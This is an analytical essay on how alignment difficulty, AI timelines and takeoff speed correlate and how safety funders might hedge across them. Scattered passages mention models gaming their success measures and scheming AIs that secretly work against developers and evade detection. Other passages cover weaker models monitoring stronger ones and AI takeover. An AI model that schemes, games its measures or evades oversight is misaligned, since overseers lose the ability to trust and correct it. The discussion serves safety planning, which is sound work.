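# How alignment difficulty, AI timelines and takeoff speed are correlated, and what that means for hedging

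## Alignment difficulty, timelines, takeoff speed and hedging

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. A central part of it is alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Funders and researchers have to commit money and years of work to alignment without knowing how much research it will take (alignment difficulty), when AI will be able to do the work of the people who now build it (timelines), or how fast AI will improve after that (takeoff speed).

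Forecasters usually estimate alignment difficulty, AI timelines and takeoff speed separately, but a plan has to work under some combination of the three. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which compares three broad plans for governing AI, favours a global moratorium on frontier development if alignment is very hard and advanced AI is a few years off. If alignment is just as hard but advanced AI is decades off, it favours ordinary regulation and international cooperation, because science has time to catch up. Knowing that alignment is hard is therefore not enough to choose a plan. It also matters a good deal whether hard alignment tends to come with short timelines, a fast takeoff, or neither.

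### What a high and a low difficulty look like

From here on, alignment difficulty means how much research is needed to make a powerful AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, regardless of how much time there is to do that research. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a well-known scale of alignment difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP (an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science) and impossible.

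*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) puts numbers on this scale, using AI models' rough estimates of the effort behind each achievement. The models estimated that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Alignment and safety research has so far taken an estimated 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, though the models disagreed widely about this total. The author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done.

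*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, 2025) describes a steam-engine world, in which alignment difficulty is low. Developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, such as a model gaming the measure of its success. In Hubinger's Apollo world, they also have to oversee systems cleverer than themselves, whose faults may be too subtle for any human to catch, and make sure that a system behaves well for reasons that will still hold where nobody can check. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He does not take this as much evidence against the Apollo world, because the problems that would make alignment hard have mostly not arisen yet, and people can still read what today's models do and judge it directly.

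Person-years are an imperfect measure of difficulty. By the same rough estimates, mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 of them into P vs. NP, fewer than steam-engine safety took. That problem is hard because few people can work on it usefully, so hiring ten times as many would not bring the answer ten times sooner. If alignment is like that, more calendar time would help more than more money.

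### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of how long AI will take to reach some threshold, and people who seem to disagree about timelines often just have different thresholds in mind. Here the threshold is full automation of AI research, unless a source uses another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones. An earlier one is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. A later one, which could come years after the Automated Coder, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

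The same group now has short timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. Three months earlier, the most bullish of these forecasters gave even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions that other people made in the same month as the update, along with the views of many sceptics.

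*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes three scenarios. In the one with the longest timeline, full automation arrives at the end of 2045. By then AI has been part of the economy for years, the safety field has had two more decades to learn and save, and China is as likely as the United States to lead in AI. In the 2027 scenario, the world at the decisive moment looks much as it does today, with no binding international agreements on AI this capable and no major US government spending on AI safety.

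A single forecasting model can produce both ends of that range. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that changing one parameter in the early-2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the date, partly because people disagreed so strongly about this point. All three methods gave similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, though the forecast had moved again by November.

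### Takeoff: how fast, and how smooth

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares how fast and slow takeoff would affect physical technology. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers. In a fast takeoff, AI then improves its own software and far exceeds human ability within months. Soon afterwards it produces technologies that humans would have needed centuries to develop. In a slow takeoff, AI's self-improvement also depends on chips and the factories that make them, so it is more gradual, but the world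 still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect neither, and think automated science would only make research modestly faster.

She also notes that people with the very shortest timelines often have a less capable kind of AI in mind. AI reaches a lower starting threshold sooner but has further to go from there, so the takeoff looks longer. A survey that let respondents choose their own threshold could therefore find that short timelines go with slow takeoffs only because respondents used different definitions.

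Takeoff speed is different from smoothness, which the literature also calls continuity. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as whether abilities improve smoothly and predictably or in sudden jumps. A smooth takeoff can be over in months, while one with a sharp jump can then continue for a decade. According to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the researcher Paul Christiano probably popularised the phrase "slow takeoff", and because he expected both longer timelines and a smoother takeoff, "slow" came to cover both. The essay tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would arrive *sooner*.

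A fast takeoff leaves less time for safety work. Today, when users trick a language model into ignoring its restrictions, the developer fixes the flaw in the next version. CeSIA worries that in a fast takeoff, developers might have to find every such flaw before release. A sudden jump in capabilities creates a different problem, because safety methods that researchers tested on the last system may not work on the next.

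### Hard in itself, or hard in the time left

People use "hard alignment" for two different quantities. One is the work required, which is alignment difficulty as defined above. The other is the shortfall, the safety work required minus the safety work done before AI becomes dangerous:

*shortfall = work required − (average work per year × years until AI becomes dangerous)*

Steam engines show that the same technical problem can leave a large shortfall in safety work or almost none, depending on the deadline. On the estimates above, engineers had put in about 3,600 person-years of safety work by around 1870, out of an eventual 15,000 to 30,000. If the world had needed safe engines by then, it would have been at least 11,000 person-years short. With a deadline of 1900, the shortfall would have been roughly zero.

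*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* likewise concludes that alignment is probably easier than Apollo, but that the field is very likely not on track to finish in time. These conclusions are consistent because the first is about the total work required and the second is about the shortfall. If the work so far is 10,000 person-years (about the middle of the estimated range) and makes up 10% to 20% of the job, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, a small fraction of Apollo. The shortfall also depends on the paper's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

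If "hard" means a large shortfall in alignment work, short timelines make alignment harder by definition, because fewer years with the same amount of work per year leave a larger shortfall. A correlation between short timelines and hard alignment that rests on this definition therefore doesn't show whether near-term AI systems would be more difficult to align than later ones.

If "hard" refers to the work required, it is an open question whether short timelines go with harder alignment, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. Forethought suggests that today's approach to AI might be unusually safe, because models that learn from human writing pick up an understanding of human values. AI that arrives soon is more likely to come from this approach, so short timelines would go with easier alignment. Others expect that if a powerful system arrives early, it will be because of a sudden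 breakthrough, which could make existing safety methods inadequate.

David Manheim's forum post *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* (2022) treated the difficulty of alignment as separate from the timing and speed of takeoff. A commenter objected that they were correlated. Manheim replied that the objection confused how hard alignment is with how long there is to solve it. The commenter accepted the distinction and said that difficulty "in practice" obviously depends on the time available, but that "intrinsic" difficulty also seemed to go with fast takeoff. Of these two claims, only the one about intrinsic difficulty needs evidence.

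### What a correlation would mean

For planning purposes, two of these unknowns are correlated if learning the truth about one should change the estimate of the other. Statisticians normally find correlations in samples, but there will be only one transition to advanced AI. As the commenter noted, logic and physics probably already determine how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff will go, so the range of possibilities reflects human ignorance.

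A table makes this concrete. Suppose someone gives hard alignment a 40% chance and short timelines a 50% chance. The numbers are made up.

| | Short timelines (50%) | Long timelines (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard alignment (40%)** | 20% if independent, 30% if correlated | 20% if independent, 10% if correlated |
| **Easier alignment (60%)** | 30% if independent, 20% if correlated | 30% if independent, 40% if correlated |

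Both versions have the same row and column totals, but they spread the probability differently over the four boxes. Someone who learns that timelines are short should raise the chance of hard alignment from 40% to 60% in the correlated version and leave it at 40% in the independent one. We cannot tell from the separate forecasts which version is right, because they are compatible with anything from 0% to 40% in the top left box.

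The full set of box probabilities is the joint distribution. Adding fast and slow takeoff gives eight boxes, and the worst is the one with hard alignment, short timelines and fast takeoff. Given a 50% chance of fast takeoff, the probability of that box would be 10% if all three variables were independent. Depending on how they are correlated, it could be anywhere from almost zero to 40%.

Such a correlation can arise because one variable causes another. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would have time to spread through society, which might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as researchers had done before. If they are right, slowing the takeoff would shrink the shortfall in safety work.

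Two variables can also be correlated because they share a common cause. In Forethought's example, if each further improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AI will take longer to automate research and will improve more slowly afterwards. Long timelines would then be evidence of a slow takeoff without causing one. A government that delayed AI by law would not make the improvements any harder to find. The delay might even create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that a new method could use at once, causing a sudden jump in progress.

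Alternatively, the correlation may exist only in people's opinions. The forum post *Continuity Assumptions* says that someone could consistently expect smooth progress in one respect and a jump in another, but that in practice the assumptions seem "strongly correlated". Christiano's pairing of long timelines with a smooth takeoff might be one example. People may hold the same two beliefs because there is good evidence for both, or because they share an education or a favourite analogy.

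It is often hard to tell whether fast takeoff and hard alignment share a cause or are just opinions that the same people tend to hold. Manheim's commenter describes pessimists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect AI's abilities to suddenly begin generalising much further at some point. Takeoff then becomes fast, they think, and whatever kept the system open to human correction stops working. If such a point exists, it is a common cause of fast takeoff and hard alignment. But the commenter also says that both conclusions rest on nearly the same analogy with human evolution: human intelligence grew abruptly, and humans then stopped pursuing what evolution had "selected" them to pursue. If the analogy is poor, both conclusions lose support, and the fact that people often hold them together is no evidence that fast takeoff and hard alignment are actually linked.

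### Portfolios, hedges and leverage

A safety portfolio is the way money and people are divided among safety projects. It resembles an investment portfolio in that different projects are useful in different futures. Forethought's examples concern timing. Detailed plans that use only today's techniques are most useful if full automation comes in 2027, while outreach to high school students, or building a safety research community in China, needs a decade or more to produce results. Which projects are useful also depends on how difficult alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) draws on the Anthropic team's view of research as progress through the possible scenarios, with each advance covering more of them.

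Preparing only for the most likely scenario wastes information about the others. A scenario with a 40% chance can be the most likely of several and still probably not happen. Trevor Levin (2026), writing in *Multiplier*, objects to treating a median date as a deadline for similar reasons, and recommends planning around the whole distribution of dates. Hedging goes further by putting more effort into a scenario than its probability alone would justify, because being unprepared for it would be harmful.

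What justifies the extra effort is leverage, meaning how much good one more unit of work does if a given scenario turns out to be the real one. The basic rule is

*weight of a scenario = its probability × the leverage in it*

so that a scenario half as likely as another deserves more of the next unit of effort if work there does more than twice as much good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason in this way about takeoff. They expect far less safety work in total if takeoff is fast, so each early contribution should count for more in that case, and they recommend that safety research focus on it as a hedge. The argument requires no special caution or dislike of risk. It is an ordinary calculation of expected benefit.

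Leverage also falls as effort accumulates, because people do the most useful projects first. Following the rule therefore usually leads to a portfolio rather than a single bet. Effort should go to the scenario with the greatest weight until falling leverage brings that weight down to the level of another scenario's. In a well-balanced portfolio, the next unit of effort would do equal expected good in every scenario that receives any effort.

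A scenario's leverage is different from its danger, though the two are easy to confuse. A scenario may be so dangerous that nothing anyone can do now would help, which leaves it with close to zero leverage, while a little work may do a lot of good in a mild, neglected one. Forethought adds a factor that people tend to leave out, which is how good the future would be if humanity did avoid an AI takeover. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth less in a world that would probably become a dictatorship anyway.

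A combination of alignment difficulty, timelines and takeoff speed may deserve more effort than the separate probabilities of its parts suggest, for either of two reasons. The parts may be more likely to occur together than those probabilities imply, or work may do unusual good if the combination occurs. People most often propose extra effort for the combination of hard alignment, short timelines and fast takeoff. That combination could be likelier than it looks, work on it could be close to hopeless, or both.

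## How short timelines and fast takeoff reduce the safety work done in time

However much research alignment requires, how much of it gets done in time depends on how fast AI advances. Short timelines leave fewer years for research and give the field less time to grow. A fast takeoff gives institutions less warning, and it shortens the period in which developers can use weaker AI systems to oversee and study stronger ones. But takeoff also supplies AI systems that can do research, perhaps in enormous numbers, and they might make up for some of the lost time.

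### Fewer years and a smaller field

The effective altruism community, a movement that supplies a good deal of AI safety's money and staff, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought. Suppose safety research grows at the same rate, and call the amount the field did in 2026 one unit. The next year then yields 1.1 to 1.25 units, and every later year yields 10% to 25% more than the year before. Over *n* more years, with yearly growth *g*, the total is

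*work done = (1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)ⁿ*

For the three arrival dates in Forethought's scenarios, that comes to:

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | More years of work | Units with no growth | Units with 10% growth | Units with 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2027** | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| **2035** | 9 | 9 | 15 | 32 |
| **2045** | 19 | 19 | 56 | 342 |

Nine times as many years yield about 14 to 26 times as much work, because the field is largest in the final years. At 25% growth, more than half of the 32 units come from the last three years before 2035, which are the first to be lost if the arrival date is earlier.

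Assuming alignment takes another 20 units of work, a made-up figure, the field will be about 19 units short if full automation comes at the end of 2027. If it comes at the end of 2035, the field will be 5 units short at the lower growth rate and will finish early at the higher one.

The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that safety research grows as fast as a community that also works on many other causes, and that a unit of work in 2035 is as useful as a unit today. All three are doubtful. Forethought warns that over long periods the movement could fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources. The 342 units in the bottom corner require a field almost 70 times its present size, which is hard to believe. If researchers do the most useful projects first, later units are worth less. Research on today's models may also have little bearing on the systems of 2035, in which case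 some of the extra years would add nothing useful. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the multiples than on the conclusion that less time means less safety work, because losing eight years would reduce the total even if the field didn't grow.

Forethought doubts that funders could make up for lost years by spending faster. On short timelines, it expects the field to lack skilled people rather than money, because it is hard to find projects that can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars when there is no time to set up organisations or train new staff. If advanced AI arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, safety researchers could also draw on another eight to eighteen years of progress in mathematics, cybersecurity and other sciences.

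One offset is that each piece of safety work may be more likely to affect the system that matters if timelines are short. Many safety researchers currently work at or with the leading AI companies, so a company is more likely to adopt a new method now than it might be in twenty years, when governments or different firms could be in charge.

### Less warning for institutions

Governments, companies and philanthropists also do or fund safety work, but they need time to notice a problem before they act on it. Forethought expects longer timelines to help because these institutions will have more years to become aware of the risk of an AI takeover and raise their spending. A slower takeoff gives them longer to mobilise and makes them more likely to have AI systems that can help them work out what is happening and what to do.

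Forethought thinks extra warning helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and great-power war, and least with subtler ones, such as the corruption of human values. AI takeover seems closer to the first kind, provided people believe the evidence for it.

Warning also requires that someone outside the company can see what is happening. A secret three-year takeoff might give governments little more notice than a three-month one. At the other extreme, Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in February 2026 that if AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late.

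### Less use of weaker systems to oversee stronger ones

Developers can study one AI system until they have good reason to trust it, and then use it to help control the next. According to Forethought, the most viable ways of preventing an AI takeover depend on this. The weaker system can supply training signals for the stronger one, monitor its behaviour, harden critical computer systems against attack and contribute to alignment research.

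The method works best when the two systems are close in ability. Suppose, as an invented example, that it takes six months to establish that a system is trustworthy. If a new generation appears every year, the newest system's overseer is one generation older. If a new generation appears every month, the overseer is six generations older, unless the developer can also speed up the study. Rapid improvement therefore makes the method work less well, even if each generation is no harder to align than the last.

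Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives another reason to want time with weaker systems. It recommends that humans hand safety work over almost completely to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and control, and less likely to be scheming (secretly working against their developers). In a fast takeoff, a company could pass through that narrow range of ability before it had finished checking whether its AI was fit for the job.

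In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that using AI to make AI safe requires a window of at least six months or a year in which AI is already very useful for safety research but isn't yet uncontrollably powerful. Even a window that long could be useless if AI became brilliant at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and that her friends who do this work already get large speed-ups from AI. She expects AI to help less with moral philosophy, negotiation and policy.

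### How much work AI researchers could do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety research. He thinks the most frightening scenarios are those in which the capabilities loop starts strongly while safety research still depends on humans, who are slow and few. The humans then run out of time unless alignment needs only a little work or developers deliberately hold back.

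In September 2025 Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued about how much safety work AI could do before that happened. They were discussing a book's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Greenblatt asked whether the claim would still hold if a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years on the problem. Habryka replied that developers were very unlikely to get that much alignment work out of AI unless they first paused or slowed down substantially.

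Greenblatt answered with an admittedly rough estimate. He assumed that an AI company spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of an AI takeover, on top of any safety work that pays for itself, and that it never slows down by more than this spending implies. He then considered separately whether the company can align the first AI capable enough to do all safety work itself, and whether that AI can keep its successors aligned while the other 95% of resources goes to capabilities.

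In his scenario for the period before the handover, this AI arrives in late 2030, five years after he was writing. AI speeds up safety research only a little in the first three years, then by an average of 2.5 times in the fourth year and four times in the fifth. The five years therefore contain about 9.5 years of research at today's pace. If the takeoff is faster and the last two stages take two months each instead of a year, the total falls to about four years of research, less than half as much, because the same speed-ups apply for twenty fewer months.

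More labour also helps little if people use it badly. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance of failure in this first part if companies allocate the 5% as he expects, and roughly 25% if they allocate it ideally. He later said that one of the numbers behind the 70% was too pessimistic.

For the period after the handover, he used a crude rule. If at least 100,000 of the new AIs could each do 20 years of work before AI became three standard deviations more capable, they would find an alignment method that kept working as AI improved. Otherwise, AI would take over. He guessed that the new AIs would run at about 40 times human speed, so the work would take half a calendar year. He thought there was about a 65% chance that AI would become three standard deviations more capable in less time than that.

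But the AIs would be improving too. Greenblatt guessed that one standard deviation of improvement would make them about three times as productive, and two about ten times. Given those numbers, he thought the safety work could succeed even if the whole climb took about 0.05 years, or 18 days. He raised his estimated chance of success for this part to perhaps 80%.

The 18-day figure may be too low. If AI progresses steadily and its productivity rises only when it reaches each new level, the 20 years of work take about 39 days. He may have assumed that productivity also rises between levels, which would lower the figure. Either way, most of the work is done late. In the 39-day version, about 70% of it is done in the final 13 days, after AI has already improved by two standard deviations. People can rely on that work only if the earlier, slower AIs have aligned the later ones.

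Habryka noticed that the amount of work had changed, since a hundred thousand AIs working for 20 years do a fiftieth as much as a million AIs working for 100 years. Greenblatt explained that the larger amount was an example of something that clearly wouldn't count as anything like current techniques, while the smaller amount was perhaps his best guess at what would remove most of the risk. He considered the difference within his margin of error. Habryka still disagreed with the estimate, but no longer felt that it couldn't possibly be right.

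Greenblatt's own assumptions support Habryka about the larger amount. A hundred thousand AIs at 40 times human speed do 4 million years of work per calendar year. At that rate, the smaller amount, 2 million years of work, takes six months. The larger amount, 100 million years, takes 25 years, or about five with the average increase in productivity from the 39-day calculation. In a takeoff that lasts months, a company could get that much work only by slowing down or by devoting far more than 5% to safety. The AI Futures Project has since proposed a long enough slowdown. Its Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, would replace the race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

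All of this assumes that enough labour would solve alignment. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, objected in the same discussion that large amounts of less intelligent labour may not produce a solution, and that humans may be unable to tell which research is promising. If he is right, neither amount matters, and a slow takeoff would help only if it gave people time to find another approach.

### Safety work per month or per step of capability

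Greenblatt's estimate suggests a general reply to the worry about fast takeoff. AIs that do research shorten takeoff because they work quickly, and they can do safety research quickly too. If both kinds of research become a hundred times faster, each improvement in capabilities still comes with as much safety work as before. On this view, counting months is misleading because what matters is the amount of safety work done per improvement in capabilities.

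Whether the reply works depends on why takeoff is fast. If a share *s* of all research labour goes to safety and the rest to capabilities, then

*safety labour per step = capabilities labour the step requires × s ÷ (1 − s)*

This formula does not include calendar time. At a 5% share, safety gets one year of labour for every 19 that go to capabilities, whether the step takes a decade or a week. If takeoff is fast because AI researchers are numerous and quick, the reply is correct about labour.

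But takeoff may instead be fast because each step requires little labour. Safety labour then shrinks in proportion. For Greenblatt's 2 million years of safety work to happen at a 5% share, the climb of three standard deviations has to require 38 million years of capabilities work. If a better idea for building AI cut that to 3.8 million, safety would get 200,000, a tenth of what he thinks is needed. Greenblatt makes the same point in words: if going from fully automated AI research to catastrophic danger takes little cognitive labour, safety gets proportionally little. With alignment difficulty fixed, this kind of fast takeoff increases the shortfall even on the measure that is supposed to make speed harmless. (Alignment might need less labour in such a world too, but that is a question about difficulty.)

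Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, considers the period after AI has taken over safety work and compares the research effort needed to keep a given level of capability safe with the effort needed to reach that level. This ratio could in principle be measured. It could be close to zero if somebody has already found a safety method that keeps working as AI improves, or safety could need ten times as much effort as capabilities. He then converts the total safety effort into lead time, the head start that the leading project needs over rivals and other outside dangers to do the extra work. He currently thinks that AIs that start out in good shape have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This estimate is encouraging about the period after a good handover, but it gives little indication of whether a fast takeoff would leave enough time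 to achieve one.

The reply is weakest for the period before the handover. Greenblatt expects AI to automate capabilities research before it can take over all safety work, which also requires good judgement on questions where nobody can easily check the answer. During this period, AI can do most of the capabilities research, while safety still depends partly on people, who need calendar time to do their work. If the period lasts eight weeks instead of two years, people have eight weeks to read results, argue about them and decide whether to trust the AI. Legislatures and regulators don't speed up much either.

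AI may not speed up capabilities and alignment research equally, even once it can do both. Carlsmith points out that capabilities researchers can often check whether a single number has improved. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people are reasonably good at judging, but some is closer to philosophy, where they have little to rely on except their own reasoning, and that part could lag. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful in the September discussion. He argued that capabilities research currently has the advantage mainly because its subject already exists, whereas alignment researchers are waiting for future systems, and that this should matter much less once AI is advanced enough to take over safety work. Greenblatt replied that one difference would remain, because AIs that scheme try to avoid detection. Shah agreed for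 research into what causes scheming, but noted that a lot of safety research doesn't require studying a real schemer.

Safety progress might also become easier relative to capabilities progress as AI improves. Redwood Research expects safety work to benefit more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work does, and during a takeoff the supply of AI thinking grows faster than the supply of chips. For now this is a guess, and the optimistic case depends heavily on such guesses. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Irving sees no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI, and he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

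The 5% share is an assumption about how companies will behave under pressure. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that none of the companies has committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour away from capabilities, and that competition might make it irresistible to keep that labour there. If the share were 1%, safety labour per step would be about a fifth of Greenblatt's figure, however long the takeoff lasted.

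## Whether short timelines and fast takeoff go together

Short timelines leave fewer years for safety work before AI automates AI research, and a fast takeoff removes most of the time afterwards. Two of the most detailed forecasting models imply that short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely. But the link is weaker than it first looks, and under some ways of measuring timelines, shorter timelines go with a slower takeoff.

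### How easy progress could cause both

The main argument for a link is that if progress is easy, AI will both arrive soon and improve fast. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, applies this argument to the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. That time depends mostly on how much harder the second AI is to build than the first. If the second isn't very hard to build, it can't be much harder than the first.

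Davidson measures difficulty by the computation needed to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020. His median was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and he also gave rough probabilities for a median a hundred thousand times smaller:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | If training takes about 10³⁶ operations | If training takes about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 1 year** | 25% | 40% |
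| **Under 3 years** | 50% | 70% |
| **Under 10 years** | 80% | 90% |

The AI that is easier to develop would also arrive sooner, so short timelines and fast takeoff go together in this comparison, though the effect is moderate. Davidson's probabilities cover the approach to human-level AI, and he called them "not robust". His best guess for the step from there to superintelligence was less than a year.

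Long timelines could also slow takeoff by using up easy sources of progress. Much of AI's recent improvement has come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training, which can't go on forever. Chips may also become harder to improve as they approach physical limits. Davidson thinks both problems are more likely to have arisen if advanced AI takes a long time to build.

Another argument concerns the order in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. AI can write better training software, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make them. Software is the quickest of these to change, because a new algorithm needs experiments and a training run but no new factory. Davidson also expects AI to automate AI research before most of the economy, because there is plenty of code to learn from, the work is mostly not physical, and AI researchers face fewer barriers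 to using AI than other industries do.

If software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, AI could go far beyond human level before anyone builds more factories. Otherwise, further progress has to wait for more chips, as in the slow takeoff that Cotra describes. In a footnote to her post on Planned Obsolescence, she adds that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for automated science.

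The correlation comes from how strong the software loop is, not from the order alone, since software would probably come first in 2045 too. If AI assistance speeds up research a lot, full automation arrives sooner, and the same assistance can keep speeding up research afterwards. But a loop could be strong before full automation and run into a bottleneck later.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates the path from today's AI to superintelligence many times, varying the quantities its forecasters are unsure about. The simulations have three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher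 and can do all the research itself. In the third, the intelligence explosion, AI improves AI until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

How fast the last stage goes depends heavily on a number called *b*. The forecasters look at how many times faster software research goes because of AI, and ask how long each doubling of that speed-up takes compared with the one before. For this calculation they count only improvements in research taste, with no additional computing power or coding help. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If it is above 1, good ideas are becoming harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them. For any *b* other than 1,

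*time for n doublings = time for the first doubling × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)*

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, then take 19 months if *b* is 0.7 and 13 years if it is 1.2. Takeoffs in the full model are usually faster than this, because computing power keeps growing and AI gets better at coding too.

In the median simulation *b* is 1.2, so taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. In 38% of simulations *b* is below 1. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of an early and very rapid takeoff, *b* was 0.7. In the newer simulations, *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder. It does the work a company could do with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its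 best one and 30 times as fast.

In the model, learning that a superhuman coder arrives early therefore about doubles the probability of a very strong feedback loop. Likewise, learning that *b* is below 0.7 about doubles the probability of a superhuman coder in 2027. The correlation is far from tight, though, since the loop is weaker than in the *AI 2027* model in 65% of the simulations with an early superhuman coder.

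The forecasters give two reasons for the result. Some of the uncertain quantities increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder, so they speed up both periods. The forecasters also assumed that research taste would tend to improve quickly in simulations where coding ability does. That may be sensible, because similar training methods could improve both skills. But the part of the correlation that comes from this assumption restates the forecasters' opinion and is not additional evidence for it. They haven't said how much of the jump from 17% to 35% would remain without the assumption.

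Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, said he didn't trust the model that much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff. His median for the Automated Coder has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and then to November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the later update, Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

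The August update added a simple way to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

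The update also made the forecast takeoff slower. Previously, a simulated AI could benefit from a new algorithm immediately. Now the developer has to train a new model first, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. The timeline and takeoff forecasts moved in opposite directions because the forecasters had learnt separate things about coding and training.

Their model still leaves out the automation of chip research and production. Halstead says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. If so, takeoff would be fairly fast even if the software loop is weak, and its speed would depend less on whether timelines are short.

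### The compute overhang

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for the opposite correlation. He reasoned that if human-level AI came early, the compute overhang would be smaller and takeoff would probably be more gradual. He also thought short timelines would make coordination easier. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, he wrote, many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest.

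One argument that takeoff would be faster if human-level AI arrives later is that chipmakers will keep adding to the world's computing power whether or not anyone knows how to build such AI. If developers find the right method in 2040 instead of 2028, they will have many more chips, and better ones, to use it on. They could train larger systems and run more copies at once, so AI might improve very suddenly.

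One objection is that AI developers could still increase their computing power a lot within a few years, so if they discovered the right method early, they would have plenty of room to scale it up. In Davidson's framework, takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on developers quickly taking over a larger fraction of the world's chips, and they have more room to do this when the fraction they already use is small.

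Altman and his critics could both be right, because spare computing power can be measured in absolute terms or relative to what AI developers already use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10 units of computing power in 2028 and developers use 2 of them, while in 2040 it has 100 units and they use 80. Spare capacity grows from 8 units to 20, so developers with a new method could run more additional AI systems in 2040. But they could multiply their computing power by five in 2028 and by only 1.25 in 2040. If the worry is a sharp acceleration relative to earlier progress, finding the method in 2028 could cause a larger one.

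Another meaning of overhang fits Altman's claim better. The first human-level AI may be very inefficient and need an enormous number of chips. If it then finds much better algorithms, the same chips could run something far more capable. With long timelines, developers may have reached human level by using huge amounts of computing power, so there would be more inefficiency to remove during takeoff.

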